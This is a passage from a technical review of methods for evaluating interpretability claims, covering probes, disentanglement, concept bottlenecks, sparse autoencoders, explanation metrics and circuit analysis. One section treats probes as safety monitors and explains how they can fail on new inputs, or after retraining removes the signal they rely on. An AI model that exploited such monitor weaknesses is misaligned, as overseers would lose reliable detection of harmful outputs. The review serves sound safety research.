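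Random word tags rule out only one shortcut, so high selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. That review of interpretability for AI safety still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls that suit its problem better. Its probes predict which internal states from a chain of thought will recover a correct answer when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama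 model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that those probes detect more than position.

### Information that a model contains but does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Madsen and colleagues, who argue for training interpretability into a model, write that a probe shows that information is decodable, "not that the model uses it".

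In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested the difference by making a property useless during training. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One group of networks trained only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help them choose an answer. A second group trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. The researchers then probed both groups for tense, using new sentences.

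For one typical architecture, the probes for tense were 82.8% accurate on the networks that did not need tense and 82.9% accurate on the others. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had already trained on other text. When the embeddings were initialized randomly instead, tense accuracy in the same architecture fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

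In a synthetic task, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at a random place in a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could tell well above chance which strings contained it. Networks with smaller representations retained less information about the *c* and did the main task equally well. A training method that discards irrelevant information could therefore lower probe accuracy while making the model easier to understand.

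Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing the property and seeing how the output changes. Elazar and colleagues call this amnesic probing. They train a linear probe for the property, delete the directions the probe relies on from the representation, and train another probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label, then have the model predict from the altered representation. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

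BERT correctly predicted 94% of words when the word itself was visible in the input. Removing part-of-speech information reduced this to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after random deletions. A probe could also easily read where phrases begin, with an accuracy of 85.1% against 59.3% for constant guessing, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal, although six is too few to rule out a correlation.

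The negative finding about phrases applies to the final layer and to visible words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Removing them at some middle layers also had an effect. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier in the network, so a property that has no effect at one layer may still matter at another.

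The positive findings have a different weakness, since deleting hundreds of directions can damage a representation in many ways. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with the original method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and two gentler ones. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average of that label's examples to the average of all others. LEACE also uses the labels to choose what to remove, and is proven to leave no linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each property is removed and, following the slash, its accuracy after the same number of random directions are removed. The starting accuracy was 94.1%.

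| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletions did more harm than targeted ones on two of the three properties, so those two results don't show whether BERT uses the properties. With the other methods, targeted deletions always did more harm than random ones. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original study suggested. For the broad part of speech, the loss falls from 32 points in that study to between 4 and 7.

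Removing the information a probe detects links the probe's result to the model's behaviour, but only approximately. These methods remove only information that a linear probe can read, and may remove correlated properties too. Later layers can also recover information removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probe accuracy on the following layers fell by only 6 to 13 points.

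### Disentanglement scores

Unlike probe accuracy, disentanglement scores depend on whether a concept occupies one unit or many. A representation is disentangled if each factor that varies in the data, such as the size or colour of an object, affects its own unit and no other.

One widely used measure is the mutual information gap (MIG), which *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced. The mutual information *I*(*z*; *v*) measures how much knowing the unit *z* reduces uncertainty about the factor *v*. The entropy *H*(*v*) is the total uncertainty about that factor. For *K* factors,

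MIG = (1/*K*) Σₖ [*I*(best unit; *vₖ*) − *I*(second-best unit; *vₖ*)] / *H*(*vₖ*)

where the best and second-best units are those with the most information about factor *vₖ*. Suppose the factor is shape, with two equally likely values, so that its entropy is 1 bit. If one unit determines the shape completely and the runner-up carries 0.1 bits about it, shape contributes 0.9 to the average. If two units both determine the shape, it contributes 0.

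The formula penalises a factor spread over several units, but not a unit that holds several factors. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that the score can be large when one unit holds all the information. Such a unit would be about as hard to interpret as possible, and the researchers had to exclude these cases by hand.

Whatever the score, a method that learns from unlabelled data faces a deeper problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such a method cannot find the right factors without built-in assumptions about the data and the model. The normal distribution provides a simple example. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution, and define

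*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

The new pair is also independent and standard normal, and anyone who knows it can calculate the old pair, so the same data could have come from either pair. But changing *z*₁ alone changes both *u*₁ and *u*₂, so a representation that is disentangled for one description is entangled for the other. We therefore cannot tell from unlabelled data which description matches human concepts.

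Real data may have structure that makes the right assumptions available, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They used six methods, with six strength settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the seed, and a badly tuned method with a good seed often scored higher than a well-tuned one with a bad seed.

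Picking the good runs takes labels, because all six scores require them. Measures that need no labels, such as how well a model reconstructs its input, were not reliable substitutes. Settings chosen on one dataset also did not transfer well to another. When the same score was used on both datasets, the transferred settings produced a model at least as good as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials. A paper that reports the most disentangled of many runs has therefore used supervision to find a model that the method would not reliably produce on its own. These experiments covered only methods for unlabelled images.

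### Concept leakage

The impossibility result does not apply to concept bottlenecks, because their training includes concept labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses two main measures, accuracy on the final task and concept accuracy, which is how accurately the bottleneck predicts the labelled concepts. High concept accuracy means that the units carry information about their concepts, but they may also carry other information, which researchers call leakage.

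Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. Their bottleneck had two units, one for "is a 4" and one for "is a 5", and the final task was to say whether a digit was odd or even. They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were now always false, so predictions based on their true values should have been right 50% of the time, but the model's predictions were right 69% of the time.

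This happened because the units give probabilities, and a digit that is clearly not a 4 can still look more or less like one. The probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also reflects where the image lies among the other digits. The second half of the network learned to use that information.

Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had already questioned whether the learned concepts correspond to anything meaningful in the input. They suspected that the extra information came from joint training, in which a network learns the concepts and the final answer together, because this reinforces any information that helps with the answer. But in the digit experiment, the concept units had finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so joint training cannot be the only cause.

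It does seem to make matters worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. They gave a jointly trained bottleneck units for the signs of only two numbers. A network given the true signs of two numbers can score 0.875, where the score is the probability that it ranks a random yes case above a random no case. The bottleneck scored 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third sign, which each of them predicted with a score of about 0.75. The leakage also distorted the explanations by making one concept seem more important to the answer than it was. Adding an unlabelled unit, as Steerling-8B does on a far larger scale, did not help in this small example because the unit did not consistently learn the missing sign.

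Rounding the probabilities to yes or no removes much of the extra information. On datasets whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy with probabilities but accuracy near 0.5, as it should be, with rounded values. A large drop after rounding therefore suggests leakage. This convenient test isn't conclusive, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of *random* yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about simple data. A later design, the "Minimal" bottleneck in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), predicts each unit from its concept as well as each concept from its unit. Predicting the unit is difficult if it contains anything besides the concept. Leakage remains a problem, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based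 Models* (2025) describes it as the most fundamental drawback of learning from labelled concepts.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers also apply probes to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations with a few active features out of many. Its encoder computes which features are active, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up one direction for each active feature. In a sparse probing test, a researcher finds the feature that best separates examples with and without a concept, then trains a probe on that feature alone. A high score suggests that the autoencoder has isolated the concept.

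Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an autoencoder performs when part of it is random. They trained one version with a decoder fixed at random directions, one with an encoder fixed at random weights, and one whose decoder directions could move only a limited distance from random starting points. The table gives results for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. In the editing test, the goal is to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

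| Version | Variance explained | One-feature probe | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match the trained autoencoders, and they found similarly small differences in scores for written explanations of the features. They attribute the probe results to the number of features, because with 73,728 to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

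"Match" slightly overstates the result, because no single baseline equals the trained version on every test. The random decoder comes closest on the probe, and the near-random one comes closest on editing. All three baselines also learn something. With a random decoder, training still determines when each feature is active, which is what the probe reads. The random encoder is a stricter test for probing, and its score of 0.64 is roughly three-fifths of the way from guessing (0.50) to the fully trained score. Over several layers and two language models, the trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the probe and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore adds something, but most of the apparent success on these tests is possible without it.

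A second experiment supports the criticism. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore describe activations quite well using features that the data does not contain. Anyone who uses autoencoder features to compare two training methods should run the random baselines on both models, since a difference that also appears with random features is not evidence of better-isolated concepts.

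### Probes as monitors

Most of these criticisms concern inferring how a model works from a probe's accuracy, which someone who only wants to monitor the model may not need to do. A probe that reliably flags the activations before a harmful answer is useful even if the model never uses the property that the probe detects. Ravichander and colleagues accept that probing can reveal what information a representation contains, however it got there, and that this matters when something else will use the representation later, as a monitor would.

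But the probe then has to work on inputs that differ from its training examples, and shortcuts can prevent this. A probe that has learned to detect early positions in a chain of thought may fail when the chains get longer. The bottleneck that predicted whether a digit was odd or even from its resemblance to a 4 depended on how the other digits were arranged in one dataset. Relying on information that the model does not use is also risky, because further training could remove it without hurting performance, and people using the probe could not tell from the model's behaviour.

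Sparse autoencoders are not an easy solution. In their review, Korznikov and colleagues list failures to generalise across tasks, settings and small changes to the input, citing, among others, a 2025 case study on detecting whether a question is answerable.

The usual measure in this literature, accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset, would not expose such failures. Ravichander and colleagues used a somewhat harder test, in which no word that reveals the property appeared in both the training and test sentences. To support a claim that a training method makes models easier to monitor, researchers would have to go further, training probes on one kind of situation and testing them on another. They would do this in both the new model and an equally capable ordinary one, with the same number of labelled examples for each.

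## Evidence from explanation scores that the training itself optimises

Researchers seldom train a network to do well on the probes they later apply to it. But some training methods include a measure of explanation quality in the loss, and researchers then report a better score on that measure as evidence of interpretability. Training is expected to improve the score, so the improvement is evidence about understanding only if the score still tracks understanding after training has optimised it.

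*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly explanation scores can fail as evidence when training optimises them. It studies explanations that highlight the words behind a classifier's decision. One common score, comprehensiveness, measures how much deleting the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence. If the classifier's confidence that a film review is positive falls from 70% to 40% after the deletion, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

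Hsia and colleagues trained a second network to recognise text with words missing, which looks unlike normal text. When that network detected a review without its highlighted words, their system reported a confidence close to zero. For complete reviews, the system returned the original model's prediction and explanation unchanged. Comprehensiveness still rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method. Even random highlights scored 0.65 with this system, while the best genuine method scored 0.38 without it.

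The trick was deliberate, but a training method could accidentally have a similar, milder effect. Comprehensiveness depends on how a model handles damaged inputs, and training can change that without improving any explanation.

### Saliency-guided training

A saliency map gives each part of an input, such as a pixel, a score for its importance to the output. The simplest maps use the gradient and often look speckled, partly because gradients can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, tried to train networks with cleaner gradients. For each training input *X*, their procedure does the following:

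1. It ranks the features of *X* by their gradients.
2. It replaces the *k* lowest-ranked features with random values, which gives a masked input *X̃*. In text, the preceding high-ranked word takes the place of a low-ranked one.
3. It runs the network on both inputs and penalises any difference between the outputs.

The loss is

*L*(*f*(*X*), *y*) + λ *D*(*f*(*X*) ‖ *f*(*X̃*))

The first term is the usual cross-entropy for the correct answer *y*. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives the same output probabilities for both inputs. The weight λ was 1 in all experiments. The penalty trains the network to ignore features that already have little effect on its output, so their gradients shrink towards zero.

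To evaluate the result, Ismail and colleagues masked features again. On handwritten digits, they blacked out the highest-ranked pixels and found that accuracy fell faster after saliency-guided training than after ordinary training, whichever saliency method ranked the pixels. On text, they used comprehensiveness and a companion score, sufficiency, which measures how much confidence falls when only the highlighted words remain, so lower is better. Sufficiency is very close to the training objective, which trains the model to give the same output after the least important words are removed.

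On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of gradient explanations improved from 0.200 to 0.240 and their sufficiency from 0.042 to 0.013. Comprehensiveness improved less on the other two text datasets, where randomly chosen words had better sufficiency than any of the saliency methods, with or without the training.

Experiments with artificial time series provide better evidence, because Ismail and colleagues planted the informative entries and did not use their locations in training. They measured how precisely each saliency map picked out those entries. The training raised precision for all six saliency methods in a convolutional network and in a modified recurrent network, but lowered it for five of the six in transformers. The test is still imperfect, because a network may solve the task with only some of the informative entries, and a faithful map would then omit the others.

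The method also lengthens training, from about 47 minutes to 155 for one image classifier. Ismail and colleagues ran no study with people, so their results do not show whether the cleaner maps help anyone.

### ExpO and its user study

Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, also put an explanation score into the loss, but then tested whether the gain was useful. Their method, ExpO, concerns local explanations, which approximate a complicated model *f* near one input *x* by a simple linear model *g*. Someone can read from *g* roughly how much the prediction would change if, say, a house had one more room. The fidelity metric is the average of

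(*g*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*′))²

over points *x*′ near *x*. Despite the name, it measures error, so lower is better.

During training, ExpO samples points around each example and fits the best linear approximation to the model's predictions there. It adds the average squared error of that fit to the loss as a penalty, so a model that is linear near its training examples incurs no penalty. The full version needs at least as many samples as there are input features, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of features. Plumb and colleagues therefore also offer a version that needs less computation because it varies only one random feature at a time.

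Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets, using new examples and two existing explanation tools. One of the tools, MAPLE, learns from the data which points count as nearby, so the test did not exactly match the training penalty. Fidelity often improved by more than half. They put the smallest gains at around 25%, though a few entries in their table are nearer 20%. Predictions were about as accurate as before or better, so the gain did not come from a less accurate model.

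In the user study, 60 people recruited online saw two models of house prices side by side, one trained normally and one with ExpO. Participants had to raise each model's predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. The explanation showed how much each change should raise the price. The features had neutral names such as "Item 7", so nobody could rely on knowledge of houses. Each person completed five rounds, and the researchers randomised which model appeared on which side.

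Plumb and colleagues removed six participants whose extremely long rounds suggested random clicking. The remaining 54 needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one (*p* = 0.001). Of these, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference. The task was also easier with ExpO for a simple program that chose its steps from the explanations alone. Some of those who preferred the ordinary model said it got them to the goal faster. Plumb and colleagues suspect that they were lucky, since a model with inaccurate explanations sometimes jumps into the target range unexpectedly.

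Plumb and colleagues conclude that fidelity remains a good proxy for interpretability even when training optimises it directly. Their study supports this for one dataset and one purpose, predicting the effects of small changes, which is what fidelity measures. Someone looking for a flaw like the asthma problem in the pneumonia model would need to know more than how the prediction behaves near a single patient.

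### Steerling-8B's additive concept layer

Steerling-8B applies the same general approach to a language model with about eight billion weights. It is a diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden tokens in a text. A transformer first turns the text into a representation *h* at each position. The concept layer then splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = *known* + *unknown* + *remainder*

Each of more than 33,000 named concepts has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned vector. The known part is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part is a similar sum over about three times as many unnamed units. The remainder is whatever is left. The last layer is linear, so the score for each possible output token splits into the same parts. Take an invented example in which the model is scoring the word "goal":

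| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (named) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Law (named) | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Unnamed unit | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Remainder | | | 0.4 |
| **Score for "goal"** | | | **3.7** |

Setting the football activation to zero while holding the other parts fixed lowers the score by 2.7, to 1.0, exactly as predicted from the table. This match is guaranteed, because removing a term from a sum lowers the sum by that term.

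If someone swaps the labels "football" and "law", both labels will be wrong, but every number stays the same and the table still predicts the effect of every edit perfectly. The table also leaves out how the transformer arrived at the activation of 0.9, although most of the model's computation takes place before the concept layer. The transformer may have detected the topic, the name of a player or the style of a match report.

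The split would be exact even with random concept vectors, since the remainder makes up any difference. Anyone could split an ordinary model's representation this way. Unlike an ordinary model, Steerling-8B was trained to make predictions from the concepts, and in some training steps it had to predict without the remainder.

### Five conditions and four metrics

Madsen and colleagues are aware that an exact sum isn't enough. They call a model inherently interpretable, for a given type of explanation and a given set of interventions, if it meets five conditions:

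- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** training prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create.
- **Interpretation:** the human-readable labels accurately describe what the variables encode.
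- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

They state that this claim does not cover every neuron. They also note that a variable labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender. This case of concept leakage would satisfy the first three conditions but violate the fourth.

Four metrics measure progress, and most of them mirror the training objectives. The values below are for Steerling-8B after its main training, after a shorter second stage and after training to follow instructions.

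| Metric | Target of training? | Main | Second stage | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Yes | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Yes | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (0–1) | Indirectly | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1–5) | Not in main training | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

Concept loss measures errors in detecting which named concepts a passage contains. A loss of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because it is averaged over all the concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any given passage. If about 10 of 33,000 concepts were present, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,000 would score about 0.003.

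Independence loss measures the overlap between the known and unknown parts. It rose sharply late in the main training, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to heavier masking of the text and greater reliance on the model's own concept predictions. A revised penalty reduced the overlap, but the overlap nearly doubled during instruction training, even with the penalty still in place. Including a measure in the training loss does not even guarantee a good score on it when other terms in the loss conflict with it.

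Concept contribution is the share of the output score that passes through the concept layer:

(|*known*| + |*unknown*|) / (|*known*| + |*unknown*| + |*remainder*|)

In the example, this is (2.5 + 0.8)/3.7, or 0.89. The named concepts alone supply only 2.5/3.7, or 0.68. A high contribution can therefore come mostly from units without labels. Madsen and colleagues point out that removing the remainder would raise the metric to 1.0 "by construction". The labels would be no more accurate. They kept the remainder because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

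Alignment is the most independent of the four scores. A language model rates how well each concept's label matches the words that the concept's vector promotes most strongly. The main training did not directly reward this match. However, the second stage included a related loss that made an activated concept raise the probability of its characteristic words, so alignment values from that stage onward are less independent.

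Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of compute. All four metrics improved with scale, both in diffusion models and in the more usual language models that predict the next token. They then used the small models to predict the scores of Steerling-8B. Concept contribution was 0.876 against a prediction of 0.915, and alignment was 3.77 against 3.87. They report a better independence loss than expected, but that result depends on the formula used for the prediction. The actual value was 1.55. A fit to compute alone predicted 2.16, while a second fit, which treated model size and training data separately and matched the small models more closely, predicted 0.62.

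These results show that the concept layer keeps working as models grow, which was far from certain. They cannot show that the layer makes a model more interpretable than an ordinary one, because an ordinary model has no concept layer to score. Madsen and colleagues trained matching models without the layer, but compared the pairs only on how well they predicted text. A direct test would need a measure of interpretability that applies to both kinds of model.

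### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to compare saliency methods, and the measure applies to any image classifier. The researcher ranks the pixels of every training and test image by saliency, replaces the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the removed pixels carried important information, the new network should do worse than one trained on images that lost the same number of random pixels.

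Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from a large set of photographs. A network trained on intact images fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar, not from lost information. When tested with retraining, three popular saliency methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than random rankings of the pixels on any of three datasets. Two methods that combine many noisy maps did much better.

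Ismail and colleagues object that a retrained network can switch to other pixels carrying the same information. On handwritten digits, where a black pixel naturally represents absence, ROAR gave different results from blacking out pixels. Hsia and colleagues add that the retrained network is no longer the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits and advise researchers, before retraining, to mask any inputs that a model is known to ignore.

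Saliency-guided training teaches a network to ignore part of its input. A map might correctly show that the network uses only a few pixels, but still score badly on ROAR, which removes those pixels and retrains, because a new network could do well with the pixels the first one ignored. ROAR is more useful for identifying maps that are no better than chance than for ranking two training methods.

Newer tests replace the missing pixels with more natural values, but the problem persists. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, notes that masking scores depend on the size of the masked patches, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. A gain that appears under only one of these choices is weak evidence for a training method.

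### Randomising the weights and the labels

Randomisation tests check whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two. In the first, the researcher replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the new saliency maps with the original. In the second, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains another network until it has memorised them. A map that looks the same after either change cannot explain what the original network learned about the images.

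The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation produces sharp, attractive maps, but it failed because they barely changed when the weights were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning. For some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the ranking of pixels by signed score no longer matched the original. People judging by eye could easily have missed the change. Tidier maps, which Ismail and colleagues offer as one sign of success, are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

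These tests also apply to models built to be interpretable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the explanation maps of one such image classifier changed greatly when its weights were randomised. This shows that the maps depend on the weights and don't merely trace edges in the image, but it doesn't show that they describe the weights' effect correctly.

The same check can serve as an untrained control for the scores. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), randomising the weights significantly raised infidelity, a measure of how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input. It barely affected max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, much like the stability metric that Plumb and colleagues report alongside fidelity.

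Steerling-8B's exact sums would fail this check, because the contributions would still add up to the output score if someone replaced all the model's weights with random numbers. Concept loss and alignment should get much worse, so those two metrics depend on what the model has learned.

### When a guarantee by design is enough

Madsen and colleagues defend their approach by pointing to a weakness in methods that explain an ordinary model after training. These methods have to assume that the model has some structure, such as a direction for each concept or a sensible response to missing words, even though nothing in training encouraged it. The resulting explanation is an estimate whose error is hard to know, and two equally accurate models can yield contradictory explanations of the same prediction. If training builds in the concept list and the meaning of "absent", every model trained this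 way at least has the same variables to inspect.

This is a good argument for nativeness and agreement. The concept activations do feed into the output, and the effect of editing one can be calculated, whereas the effect of editing a direction found by a probe has to be tested. But the guarantee covers only the scores for a single prediction with the other parts held fixed. Once a changed token enters the text, it affects later predictions in ways the sum does not capture.

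Training on masked text makes only some interventions valid. Steerling-8B was trained on many texts with masked tokens, so replacing a word with the mask symbol gives it a kind of input it was trained on, which is not true of an ordinary language model. But its method for scoring input words averages gradients along a path from the mask symbol to the actual word. Madsen and colleagues describe this path as lying within the training distribution, although training replaced whole tokens and never included the blends in between.

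The architecture provides a place for each label, and the loss encourages the model to use it, but only measurement can show whether a label fits (interpretation) and how much of a prediction the named concepts account for (coverage). For these two conditions, a model that is interpretable by design needs the same kinds of evidence as an explanation made after training, including studies with people, which Madsen and colleagues ran for their concept labels.

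## Evidence from circuit size and ablation tests

Circuit size applies to ordinary models too, unlike the scores for Steerling-8B's concept layer. For any network that does a task, researchers can search for the smallest set of parts that is enough to do it. If a training method yields much smaller circuits at equal capability, a person following the computation has less to read. Gao and colleagues made smaller circuits their main evidence for weight-sparse transformers, which they presented at OpenAI in November 2025.

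### Training and pruning a weight-sparse transformer

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with eight layers, on Python code that larger models had written. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with every weight in use and gradually lowered the share that could be nonzero, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if its next update was large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They constrained activations less, leaving about one in four nonzero.

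To compare circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

In this work, a circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that all layers share. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues prune the trained model:

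1. They give every node an on/off switch. A node that is off keeps a fixed activation, its average over the training text, whatever the input. This is called mean ablation.
2. An optimiser adjusts the switches, but not the model's weights, to reduce a combination of the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
3. A final search finds the number of nodes at which the loss on the task reaches 0.15.

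A loss of 0.15 means the right token typically gets a probability of about 86%. Splitting the probability evenly between the two answers would give a loss of 0.69. Gao and colleagues tuned the procedure's many settings separately for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs for each.

Averaged over the tasks, a sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. The ratio was similar at other target losses. Wider models had both lower pretraining loss and smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

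Training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute than a dense model of comparable capability, partly because AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units built for solid blocks of numbers, which process scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. They hope to use them to learn about dense models, for example by steering a dense model through a sparse one trained alongside it.

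### What a count of edges measures

A count of edges partly reflects how sparse the whole network is. Suppose that 20 nodes feed into 20 others. A dense network has 400 edges between them, but a network with only a sixteenth of its weights nonzero has about 25, even though the number of nodes is the same.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers that had weights removed after ordinary training. With 70% of the weights removed, the circuits had about a third as many weights as those in the original model, and with 90% removed, about a ninth as many. But they had slightly more nodes than the original circuits, and Zhang argues that nodes are the units a reader has to interpret.

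Fewer edges are still useful, because a neuron with five inputs is easier to understand than one with five thousand. The best circuits in the weight-sparse models also have few nodes and few edges. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In a network that keeps one weight in 1,000, 12 nodes picked at random would usually have no connections between them, so the pruning has found parts that are connected.

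Another difficulty is that nobody knows the true minimum circuit size. The reported size is that of the smallest graph a fixed algorithm recovers at a chosen threshold, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) notes of its own comparison. Gao and colleagues admit that their pruning often keeps unnecessary nodes. If it does so more often in dense models, where each node has many more connections, the 16-fold figure is too high. The figure also comes from one sparse and one dense model, so it doesn't show how much the ratio varies between seeds.

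### Sufficiency and necessity

A small circuit matters little if the model does not depend on it. Researchers usually test this with two kinds of ablation. In the sufficiency test, they ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model can still do the task. In the necessity test, they ablate only the circuit and check whether the model fails.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common way to score both. Let *m* be a measure of performance, such as how far the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's. Then

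sufficiency = (*m*(circuit alone) − *m*(all ablated)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(all ablated))

If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model scores 1 and the circuit alone scores 4.8, the circuit's sufficiency is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. The necessity test applies the same formula to the model's score *without* the circuit. If that score is 1.4, the result is 0.1, and a perfect circuit would give 0. Papers on circuits usually call sufficiency "faithfulness", but this is narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a circuit can reproduce the model's output through a computation that the model does not use.

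The circuits of Gao and colleagues pass both tests. Freezing every node outside the circuit at its average leaves the task loss at the target, while freezing only the circuit's nodes raises it sharply. OpenAI reports the same for the edges of the string-closing circuit, without which the model fails.

A circuit can be sufficient without being fully necessary, since a network may have more than one way to reach an answer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do next, they found 11 neurons that alone gave the word "eat" 95% of its original probability. Without those neurons, the model still gave it 20%. Each of these circuits also explains only one prediction, whereas those of Gao and colleagues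 have to work for a whole task.

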